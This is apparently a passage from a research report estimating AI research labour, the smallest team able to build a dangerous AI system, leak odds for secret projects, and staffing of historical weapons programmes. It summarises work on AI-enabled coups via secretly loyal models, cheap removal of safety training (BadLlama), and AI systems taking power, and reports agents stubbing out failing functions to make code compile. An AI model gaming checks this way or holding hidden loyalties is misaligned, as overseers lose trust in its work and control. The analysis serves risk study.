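In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use the largest baseline, all human research effort in the world. They estimate that this effort grows by about 4% a year, close to the UN's figure for growth in the number of researchers, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Even if AI now contributes very little, growth that fast would soon take it past the human total.

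An error in the baseline matters little to this argument because it only shifts the date of the crossover. The world has about 58 times as many full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers across all fields as it has in AI. Using the global baseline instead of the AI one would delay the crossover by about 15 months at 25-fold annual growth. The delay would be more than two and a half years at 4.6-fold growth, which is Li's estimate for the capacity to run agents on AI chips in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Better software could make up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But that makes last year's capabilities cheaper, and companies usually want to run their newest models.

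### Why the baseline decides the result

The baseline can determine the estimate of how much AI speeds up research at a particular time. Adding 30,000 researcher-equivalents multiplies a workforce of 5,000 by 7, but a workforce of 500,000 by only 1.06. The table uses the estimates from earlier sections and also shows the result if all 7 million of Epoch AI's digital workers were as good as human researchers.

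| Human baseline | Size | With 30,000 added | With 7 million added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research staff of one large company (example) | 5,000 | 7 times | 1,400 times |
| Frontier technical staff | 10,000 | 4 times | 700 times |
| AI researchers (FTE) | 240,000 | 1.13 times | 30 times |
| All researchers (FTE) | 14 million | 1.002 times | 1.5 times |

These are increases in the workforce. The increase in speed would be smaller, for the reasons given in the previous section.

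Epoch AI's article compares its figure of 7 million with about 10,000 employees at frontier companies, not all of whom do research. That baseline is suitable for estimating how much faster those companies could improve their own models. It exaggerates the effect on AI as a whole, since 30,000 agents at one company don't speed up work at other companies or in universities.

The global AI baseline has the opposite fault, since even a large increase at one leading company would barely change the total of 240,000. That total is also very uncertain.

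Newer forecasts compare AI agents with larger groups of workers because they count many more agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate how many AI chips can be built with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on today's most capable models. Working day and night, those agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The US has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

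If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents. That raises the count at least elevenfold, although each agent would probably do worse work. Li and Bye state that they compare only hours and that quality varies. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

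### Testing the conversion at Anthropic and OpenAI

We can check the conversion against Anthropic's figures. Suppose Anthropic has 2,000 human researchers. If every 40 hours of agent time were worth a researcher's week, its 30,000 agents would bring the workforce to 128,000, or 64 times as many. Progress would then be 8 times as fast with a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.5, and 64 times as fast with a λ of 1. Even if the company had 10,000 human researchers, progress would be 3.7 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, whereas Anthropic reports less than a sustained doubling.

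The same calculation in reverse gives a rough upper limit on how many researchers the agents are equivalent to. With 2,000 researchers and a λ of 1, a speed-up of less than two means that the agents add the equivalent of fewer than 2,000 researchers, or one for every 15 agents. With a λ of 0.5, the limit is 6,000, or one for every five agents. The agents could be equivalent to more researchers than this if a shortage of computing power for experiments is holding back progress.

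Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was at AL5, but more than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

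The 26% figure describes how Anthropic does its work and doesn't by itself show how much more work gets done. It is also a prototype measure, in which Anthropic's own models rate the work based on internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

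OpenAI measures agent time differently. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents had still worked less than people. If an agent-workday were worth a human one, OpenAI's people and agents together would equal 4.1 times its human workforce. Anthropic's agents, counted by the hours they run, would provide 63 workdays for each of 2,000 researchers. The two companies are unlikely to differ twentyfold in how much they use agents, so they are probably counting different things. For example, one company may include agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish.

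OpenAI's spending is another check on the token conversion. The median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at customer prices. At $22 an hour, $600 buys about 27 hours of agent time, or 3.4 workdays, close to the 3.1 that OpenAI logged. The match may be partly luck, because the heaviest users spend over ten times the median. At $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $600 buys 24 million tokens. The conversion based on human thinking speed counts every 240,000 tokens a day as one digital worker, so it gives 100 workers for one researcher, about 30 times OpenAI's own count.

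### Tasks that still need a person

In September, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during over half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% and 13% in March.

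Agents therefore save a lot of human time, but the need for supervision limits how much. Suppose a researcher spends half an hour checking each three-hour task, and another hour on each of the 54% that the agents can't finish alone. The average task then takes 1.04 hours of her time, so she completes 2.9 times as many tasks as she would alone. The agents add 1.9 researcher-equivalents on this kind of task, whether she runs five agents or fifty. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

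The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. Good results on one task can't make up for bad results on another if a project needs both. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, such as choosing what to study.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the remaining human work matters:

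speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/k)

Here a is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 1.35 times as fast, no matter how many agents it added. To double the company's speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

The true speed-up is probably above 1.35, because AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If Claude made the 26% ten times as fast and another 64% one and a half times as fast, the company would work 1.8 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but they show that AI can be involved in over 90% of Anthropic's research without doubling its speed. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, because research has many possible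 bottlenecks.

Copies of a model can share code, results and their full working memory without any training period, so a large group of them may be easier to coordinate than a large group of people. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the thousandth copy may propose an experiment that the first has already tried. Trammell suggests measuring how these traits affect research by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Comparing the results with a similar test on people would show how many agents it takes to match one researcher, at least on that problem.

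## How small a group could build a dangerous AI system

The smallest group that could build a dangerous AI system ranges from a few people to several hundred, depending on how much of the work others have already done. Creating a frontier model before anyone else probably takes hundreds of researchers and engineers. Reproducing a model whose main methods are public might take one or two hundred. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers set during training), a handful of people can adapt it.

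Adapting a model can be very cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), four researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The model then answered requests it would have refused before, but it gained little new ability. The danger from such a group therefore depends mostly on how capable the best public model is.

### Staff at the leading companies

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its workforce grew about 2.7-fold a year. Anthropic was already building some of the most capable models at the end of 2024, so about 940 people, including staff in sales, law and administration, were enough to do this at that time.

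Totals like these overstate the size of the technical team. For example, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI's planned hires for 2026 included product development and sales staff as well as engineers and researchers. The research figures in the table are the estimates from earlier sections.

| Company | All staff | Research staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
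| OpenAI | 4,500 (March 2026) | 400–850 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | – |
| Google DeepMind | About 6,500 on LinkedIn | 1,300–1,800 (2025) |
| DeepSeek | – | More than 200 |

The Google DeepMind total from LinkedIn may be too high, since LinkedIn also listed 6,500 people at OpenAI, well above the 4,500 that the Financial Times reported. Figures for xAI and Mistral are even less reliable, because the counts in earlier sections combine them with other companies.

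### Who is on an author list

Counting the authors on a company's report about its model is another way to estimate the size of a team. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, has 31 authors. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model has about 200, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000.

Much of the 100-fold difference in length between the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-3 author lists comes from whom each company chooses to credit, rather than from how many people it took to build each model. Even the GPT-3 list includes people outside the core team. The paper credits seven of its 31 authors with implementing the large models and the software to train them. Others collected data, ran tests or studied how people might misuse the model. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and people who work on business and compliance.

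Author lists also leave out many people whose work a model depends on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computing cluster that Microsoft provided, and the 31 authors don't include the staff who built and ran that cluster or the people who designed and made the chips. The paper on InstructGPT, a 2022 version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better, has 20 authors, but OpenAI also hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers.

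A small group that can rent computing power and buy data doesn't need to employ these outside workers, so it may need to recruit and trust few people beyond its core team. But a group that has to hide from its suppliers, or that loses access to them, would have to do much more of the work itself.

### From people to person-years

The table gives a rough estimate of the person-years of work that each task needs, excluding suppliers.

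| Task | People | Time | Person-years | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creating a frontier model first | 500 | 18 months | 750 | Half of the 1,000 technical staff that an earlier section assumed for an average leading company |
| Reproducing a known model | 150 | 12 months | 150 | DeepSeek's V3 author list, without annotators and business staff |
| Adapting a public model | 4 | 3 months | 1 | The size of the *BadLlama* team, with a guess at the time |

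The estimates for creating and reproducing a model could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Companies don't publish how many of their staff work on each model, and DeepSeek is an imperfect example of reproduction because its researchers also developed their own methods.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 50 people could create a frontier model in 15 years, although that is also 750 person-years. Some steps take the same time however many people are available, such as the final training run and the tests that follow it. On the remaining work, a larger team progresses faster, but less than proportionally. Suppose 6 of the 18 months are fixed and the parallelisation exponent (λ) for the rest is 0.75. For a team of N people:

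time in months = 6 + 12 × (500 ÷ N)^0.75

| Team | Time | Person-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 46 months | 380 |
| 500 | 18 months | 750 |
| 1,000 | 13 months | 1,100 |
| 5,000 | 8 months | 3,400 |

The team of 100 uses about half as many person-years as the team of 500, because its members duplicate less of each other's work. But it takes almost four years, and by then its model would no longer be at the frontier. Ten people would need 19 years by this formula, and in practice they would probably never finish, because they couldn't cover all the specialisms the work requires.

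The number of people needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time, even as companies hire more people to stay at the frontier. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. If all of them had worked on the model full time for a year, the total would be 31 person-years, a small fraction of the estimate for a frontier model today. For its predecessor, GPT-2, the number of people needed has already fallen to about one. The consultancy study described earlier defined an expert as someone able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch. If a certain level of capability is dangerous, the smallest group that can reach it will keep shrinking after the first company gets there.

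### Whether AI assistance lowers the number

The best-documented case of AI replacing a software team comes from ordinary programming. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took one engineer 11 days, with about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at peak. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at customer prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

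Three engineers together work about 690 days in a year, so on Sumner's estimate the agents cut the human work by a factor of about 60. Nobody has tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that Anthropic had already put the translated code into a widely used product.

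The task suited AI agents unusually well. Bun's existing tests included more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could compare every piece of new code with a known correct result. The agents also copied the old design instead of inventing a new one.

The work still needed an expert to supervise it. Early on, the agents undid each other's changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He noticed both problems and changed the instructions. The translation also introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has since fixed, and the code went through 11 rounds of security review after the 11 days.

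Reproducing a known AI model resembles the Bun project more than creating a new model does, because the team can check its results against published scores. Suppose 90% of the work of reproducing a model is as easy to check as Bun's code, but only 60% of the work of creating one is. If AI cuts the human work on those parts by a factor of 60 and leaves the rest unchanged, the team of 150 reproducing a model shrinks to about 17 people, and the team of 500 creating one shrinks to about 205. These percentages are invented to illustrate why AI assistance could help imitators more than the leading companies.

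So far, AI assistance hasn't led the AI companies to employ fewer people. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research. Over roughly the same period, the company's staff grew more than fivefold. Anthropic may want to do far more than it did in 2024, so its growth doesn't show that the old work still needs as many people.

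A small group that relies on a company's model can lose access to it. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model Sumner used was temporarily unavailable because of US export controls. The company can also monitor how customers use its model. A group that runs a public model on its own chips avoids both problems, but is limited to the quality of the models that are public.

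### A large staff as a safeguard

If a project needs many people, its leaders have to persuade or deceive all of them. Any of them might refuse to work on something dangerous, or tell a journalist or a regulator about it. If each employee independently has a 2% chance of disclosing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 employees and 87% with 100.

The safeguard is weaker if employees have strong reasons to stay quiet. Based on figures from IBTimes UK, options that Anthropic employees couldn't yet exercise were worth about $48 billion in June 2026, an average of $9 million for each of the 5,300 employees the company had in September. The filing doesn't show how the options are distributed, so many employees surely hold far less, but some would give up a fortune by resigning. Employees can also work on a harmful project without knowing it. An engineer who keeps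 a training run going may not know what data the model is learning from.

People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by letting a few leaders replace those people with AI systems.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup possible. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would spread as governments and armies adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. To prevent this, they propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, test them for secret loyalties, and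 share access to powerful systems among several independent groups.

AI systems could also refuse, but a thousand copies of a model don't provide the same protection as a thousand employees, because the copies tend to make the same decision. If a model has a 2% chance of refusing and all its copies behave alike, the chance that any of them refuses stays at 2% however many copies the leaders use. A model that reliably refuses could be a stronger safeguard than a human workforce, as long as the leaders can't retrain it. The protection would then depend on the few people who control the training.

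Leaders who replace their staff with AI systems also have to trust those systems. If the systems have aims of their own, there may be nobody left who could notice or stop them. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway and make it easier for the AI systems to take power themselves.

The argument also depends on AI being able to do nearly all of the work. In late 2026, people at OpenAI still had to help AI with most of the longer research tasks, so a company would need many human researchers to build a frontier model in secret.

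### How the chance of a leak grows

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He developed it to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance of revealing it each year, deliberately or by accident, and that a single leak exposes the whole project:

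L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

L is the chance that the secret has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's yearly chance of revealing it.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals by assuming that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out. PRISM, the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed, had lasted about six years at an agency with 30,000 staff, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. Misleading forensic work at the FBI laboratory, which had about 500 staff, gives 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

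The table applies both rates to a secret two-year AI project. The numbers of people match the three tasks above, and the last row assumes that everyone at a large company knows about the project.

| People who know | Chance of a leak at 4 in a million | Chance of a leak at 245 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 5,000 | 4% | 76% |

By these figures, a short project could probably stay secret even with a large staff. At the higher rate, 500 people would have a 79% chance of keeping the secret for two years. Grimes's conclusion that large conspiracies fail applies mostly to longer periods and larger groups. At his lowest rate, 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of a leak.

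The leak rates are very uncertain, though. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes counted everyone at each institution instead of only the people in a position to know. Grimes did this deliberately to get a low estimate of p. If only 300 of the 30,000 staff at Snowden's agency knew about PRISM, p would be 100 times as high, and a group of 500 people would have a 31% chance of a leak within two years.

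On the other hand, all three scandals became public. Nobody knows how many similar secrets never did, but including them would lower p. Hagen also doubts that three such different cases can support a general rate. The philosopher M Dentith, whom he cites, adds that the people who exposed the scandals were outsiders who discovered what was going on, not conspirators. Hagen partly defends Grimes, because all three people worked for the institutions involved. At an AI company, colleagues who happen to come across a secret project might therefore expose it too.

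A leak doesn't always stop a project. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed problems in the FBI's forensic work, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, and the experiment still went on for decades. A project may also need to stay secret only until it succeeds, because a leak that reveals a dangerous model after its developers have used it may come too late.

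The formula also has a mathematical fault. The term in the inner brackets can never exceed 1, so the predicted average never exceeds one leak a year, however many people know the secret. Even an unlimited number of people would have a 37% chance of keeping it for a year, which makes no sense. Replacing the term with N × p removes this limit. The change hardly affects the results for small groups, but for 5,000 people at the higher rate, it raises the chance of a leak within two years from 76% to 91%.

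The original version also gave wrong results when the number of people changed over time. The magazine Little Atoms found that the curves for a shrinking group were based on its current size, as if it had been that size from the start. Grimes corrected the equation five weeks after publication, in *Correction* (2016), and noted that his main results assume a constant number of people. The correction matters for AI companies because people who leave still know the secret. If a team of 500 replaces a fifth of its members every year, 700 people know after two years.

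The model is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting leaks. For small groups, ten times as many people means roughly ten times the chance of a leak, whatever the true value of p. But the members' loyalty and how well leaders restrict information can matter as much as the group's size. Governments have kept secret some weapons programmes that employed far more people than any AI company does.

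### Detecting a secret project

Large projects leave traces when they hire, and some countries require companies to report how many people they employ. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, found in company accounts that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them. Such pay suggests many of them have rare skills, but the accounts don't show what they work on.

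A secret team inside a large company would be much harder to notice. Anthropic added about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. By the estimate above, a team of 150 is enough to reproduce a known model. That would be less than one month's growth and about 3% of the workforce, so a regulator who watched only total headcount would almost certainly miss it.

Computing power is a better sign of an attempt to build a frontier model. Mint reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, or about $170 million per employee. A new group might persuade a few hundred researchers to join it, but it could hardly raise that much money in secret. It would also need chips, electricity and data centres, and the suppliers would know about the purchase. The contracts in Anthropic's filing involve at least eight other companies,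 including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX.

The hardest frontier project to detect is probably one inside a company that already has the chips. Its leaders could divert some of them without buying more, and outsiders would see no change in the company's buildings or electricity use. Colleagues who compete for computing time might notice the shortage. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare the chips in use with a list of approved training runs.

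Computing power limits groups less if they reproduce older models. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about two months, not counting earlier experiments. Many ordinary data centres have room for that number of chips. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient every year, training an equally capable model in the same time would take about 25 such chips four years later. Adapting a public model already takes so few people and so little computing that counting researchers or chips is unlikely to detect it, so any safeguard has to come before the developer releases the weights.

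## How many people a weapons programme needs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons with about 400 people directly involved, while the United States hired almost half a million people to build the world's first. But the South African figure leaves out thousands of people who supplied materials, parts and services, and the American figure includes every construction worker. In both countries, only a small minority of the people who contributed knew how to make the weapon itself.

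### Hires and employees in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) takes that number from a once-secret history of the project's personnel. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives about 130,000.

The personnel history also shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein excluded people hired after the war ended in August 1945 and got about 485,000, nearly four times the peak. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives more than 500,000, but over five years, so the two figures are compatible.

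The gap between employees and hires comes from turnover. At Hanford, one of the two big production sites, 20% of construction workers left in an average month. At that rate, keeping 1,000 jobs filled for a year takes 2,400 replacements. Someone who left and came back may also have been counted twice, so the 485,000 hires could represent fewer people.

Neither number measures how much work the bomb took. Employment peaked at 125,310, so the project used at most 376,000 person-years of work in the three years to August 1945. The true figure must be well below that, because the project had almost no staff in late 1942.

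Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2% of the programme's peak employment. His data cover contractors' employees, so they may leave out soldiers who worked there. They also don't separate scientists from clerks and cooks.

### South Africa's 400

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971 and stopped making weapons in 1989. André Buys, an engineering professor who later surveyed the former staff, described them in a paper for the Nautilus Institute's *Workshop on Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear Proliferation* (2011). About 400 people in all worked for the two organisations directly involved, a division of the country's atomic energy agency and a factory run by the state arms company, Armscor. The staff at any one time never exceeded 80 in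 the early programme or 223 in the weapons programme that followed.

David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security puts the workforce at about 100 in the early 1980s. Of these, 40 worked directly on weapons, including 20 who built them, and the other 60 were administrators and guards. By 1989 the workforce had grown to 300, about half of them in weapons work. His 1989 total is about a third more than Buys's maximum of 223, possibly because the two men counted support staff differently.

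A reader could therefore find figures of 20, 223, 300 or 400 people for the same programme, and each would be a fair answer to some question. The figure of 20 is the easiest to misuse, because those 20 people depended on designers, on uranium from another organisation and on a civilian nuclear industry.

Buys estimates that 55% of the 400, or 220 people, had knowledge that might help another country build a weapon. Of the 118 people who replied to his survey, 11% had a doctorate, and about a quarter said they had gained knowledge so specialised that it was useless to them afterwards. If the same shares applied to all 400, about 44 people had a doctorate and about 100 had gained such specialised knowledge. These last two figures are rough, because Buys found his respondents through an informal list that former colleagues kept.

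Even 220 is too low as a count of everyone whose skills could spread. After South Africa finished its uranium enrichment plants, some former subcontractors used what they had learned to supply the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. They made parts for Libya between 1999 and 2003, and South African police arrested three of them in 2004. None of these subcontractors belonged to the group of 400. The Nautilus Institute paper estimates that suppliers and other indirect staff were "probably in the thousands" and notes that many had sensitive skills, though none knew about the whole programme.

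### Two totals for the Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, in violation of a treaty that took effect in 1975. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, Jonathan Tucker relays staff figures from Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work:

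| Organisation | People, according to Alibek |
| --- | --- |
| Biopreparat | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| Ministry of Defence | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | About 10,000 |
| Academy of Sciences, Ministry of Health and others | About 5,000 (the remainder) |
| Total | About 70,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists gives a much lower total, between 25,000 and 32,000. Part of the difference may come from staff who did civilian work. According to the federation, Biopreparat's staff were split about evenly between developing new weapons and developing cures or antidotes. If the whole programme were split the same way, about 35,000 of the people in Alibek's total would have worked on weapons, which is not far above the federation's upper figure. Alibek was also better placed to know how many people worked at Biopreparat than at the ministries, so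 his total is probably less reliable than his Biopreparat figure.

Scientists and engineers made up 22.5% of Biopreparat's employees. Calling the whole 70,000 "bioweapons scientists" wrongly counts all R&D personnel as researchers and also includes factory staff who did no R&D.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Several were reserve factories that could start large-scale production if a war with the United States seemed likely. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The Soviet leadership had expanded it in the early 1970s to exploit molecular genetics, but after almost two decades of work by tens of thousands of people, the stockpiles still consisted of older, unmodified strains.

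### Why the totals differ

Some weapons work has involved far fewer people. In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964 to 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. Three people took part in all, and the laboratory judged their design credible. They did not make any nuclear material or build the weapon.

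Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, tried to make chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. A former graduate student in virology led the biological work, and a man with a master's degree in organic chemistry led the chemical work. The sect's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, found that even the chemical programme had serious trouble producing and delivering its weapons.

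| Programme | Total employment | Scientists and engineers | People with critical knowledge | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at peak, about 485,000 hires by August 1945 | – | At most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos and related sites | The first atomic bombs |
| South Africa, nuclear | About 400 directly, probably thousands indirectly | About 210 graduates | About 220 | Six weapons and parts of a seventh |
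| Soviet Union, biological | 25,000–70,000 | At least 9,000 | – | 13 tested agents and a large production capacity |
| Aum Shinrikyo | – | Small teams | One leading specialist for each programme | A deadly chemical attack, failed biological attacks |
| Nth Country Experiment | 3 | 3 | 3 | A design on paper |

The graduate figure for South Africa assumes that 53% of all 400 staff had a degree, the same share as among survey respondents. The Los Alamos figure is an upper limit because many people there had no special knowledge of the bomb, although some people with that knowledge worked elsewhere.

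Most of the variation in the table comes from production. A few people can do the design, which is largely intellectual work. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that only three engineers worked on South Africa's early design research, and that the designers later had to wait for the uranium plant to catch up. We can therefore learn almost nothing about whether building a bomb became easier between 1945 and 1967 by comparing the Manhattan Project's total with the three physicists at Livermore.

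A larger arsenal also takes more people to build. At its peak, South Africa's programme could make only one or two weapons a year, which was enough for a government that says it meant to use them for political pressure. The Soviet Union kept factories in reserve for a major war.

The evidence is mixed on whether the first country to build a nuclear weapon needs far more people than later ones because it has to try methods that turn out not to work. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people to build its first atomic bomb, more than the United States, even though it knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen some of the plans. But the Soviet Union also had to build a new industry, while South Africa started with one. *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton, 1999) reports that South Africa sent more than ninety scientists and technicians to American nuclear facilities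 for training, in an arrangement that followed its uranium sales to the United States. Inheriting an industry and a trained workforce may reduce the number of people a latecomer needs more than knowing that the weapon works.

### The argument from the number of skilled people

Some writers on biological risk reason in the opposite direction. They start with the number of people who already have relevant skills and estimate how often one of them would cause a catastrophe:

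successful attacks per year = people able × share willing to try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first two terms give the expected number of attempts, and the third gives the share of those attempts that work.

John Sotos used a model of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) to try to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He estimated how many people could misuse biotechnology by counting authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. His model predicted that a civilisation like ours would typically last decades to centuries, even if very few people wanted to destroy it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that thousands of people may soon be able to start a pandemic. He based this on the number of people with advanced training in relevant fields.

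Sotos counts people who have published, which includes statisticians who have never worked in a laboratory. Esvelt's count is close to a count of people with doctorates, which leaves out technicians. Tucker points out that Soviet technicians acquired sensitive knowledge although few of them had a PhD. Neither count shows whether a person could carry out a whole project alone.

The table uses invented numbers to show how the result changes with each factor. "Success" means an attack that kills a very large number of people.

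| Case | People able | Willing to try each year | Chance of success | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 33 years |
| Fewer people able | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 330 years |
| More people willing | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 3.3 years |
| Much lower chance of success | 30,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3,300 years |

A tenfold error in any factor changes the result tenfold, but some factors are more uncertain than others. Suppose the number of capable people could be wrong by a factor of 3, the chance of success by a factor of 10 and the share willing by a factor of 30. Combining these on a logarithmic scale, as for the estimate of AI researchers, gives a total uncertainty of a factor of 70, so the average wait could be anywhere from six months to 2,300 years. Knowing the exact number of capable people would only reduce that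 factor from 70 to 61, so a better count of scientists would do little to narrow this estimate.

If the number of skilled people had been about the same for 20 years and nobody had carried out such an attack, an average wait of less than about seven years would be unlikely. With one attack every 6.7 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 5%. This limit would no longer hold if new tools made success more likely or gave the skills to more people.

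The factors also have to describe the same group of people. A broad count of people who are able includes many with modest skills, so the group's average chance of success is low. Multiplying a count of all biomedical authors by the success rate of an expert team would exaggerate the risk, perhaps enormously.

### How many skilled people are willing

The collapse of the Soviet programme, when thousands of specialists lost their pay or their jobs, provides some evidence of how willing scientists are to join a weapons programme. Issues in Science and Technology reports that Iran offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, when senior scientists in Russia were owed about $100 a month and often didn't receive it. Most of the scientists Iran approached turned it down. Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five of their colleagues had gone to Iran.

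Five people out of Biopreparat's 9,000 scientists and engineers is one in 1,800. The real share could be higher, because some scientists may have left unnoticed or helped from home by email and fax. But it can't be very high if Leitenberg is right that "virtually no proliferation apparently took place" from the programme. Scientists willing to sell their skills also need a buyer. One former institute director wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow and heard nothing back.

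These scientists were deciding whether to take a well-paid job with a foreign government. Far fewer people would want to kill strangers indiscriminately, for no pay and at great risk to their own families. So one in 1,800 is probably much too high an estimate of the share of scientists who would attempt an attack alone.

This estimate is much too low for a state programme. The Soviet Union found tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons, because it could offer careers and housing, appeal to patriotism and punish refusal. A state can also use people who don't know what they are working on. In South Africa, managers told the staff who made weapons-grade uranium that it was for a research reactor. The formula assumes that a fixed share of the population is willing, but that share depends mostly on who is recruiting and what they reveal about the work.

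### Tacit knowledge and teamwork

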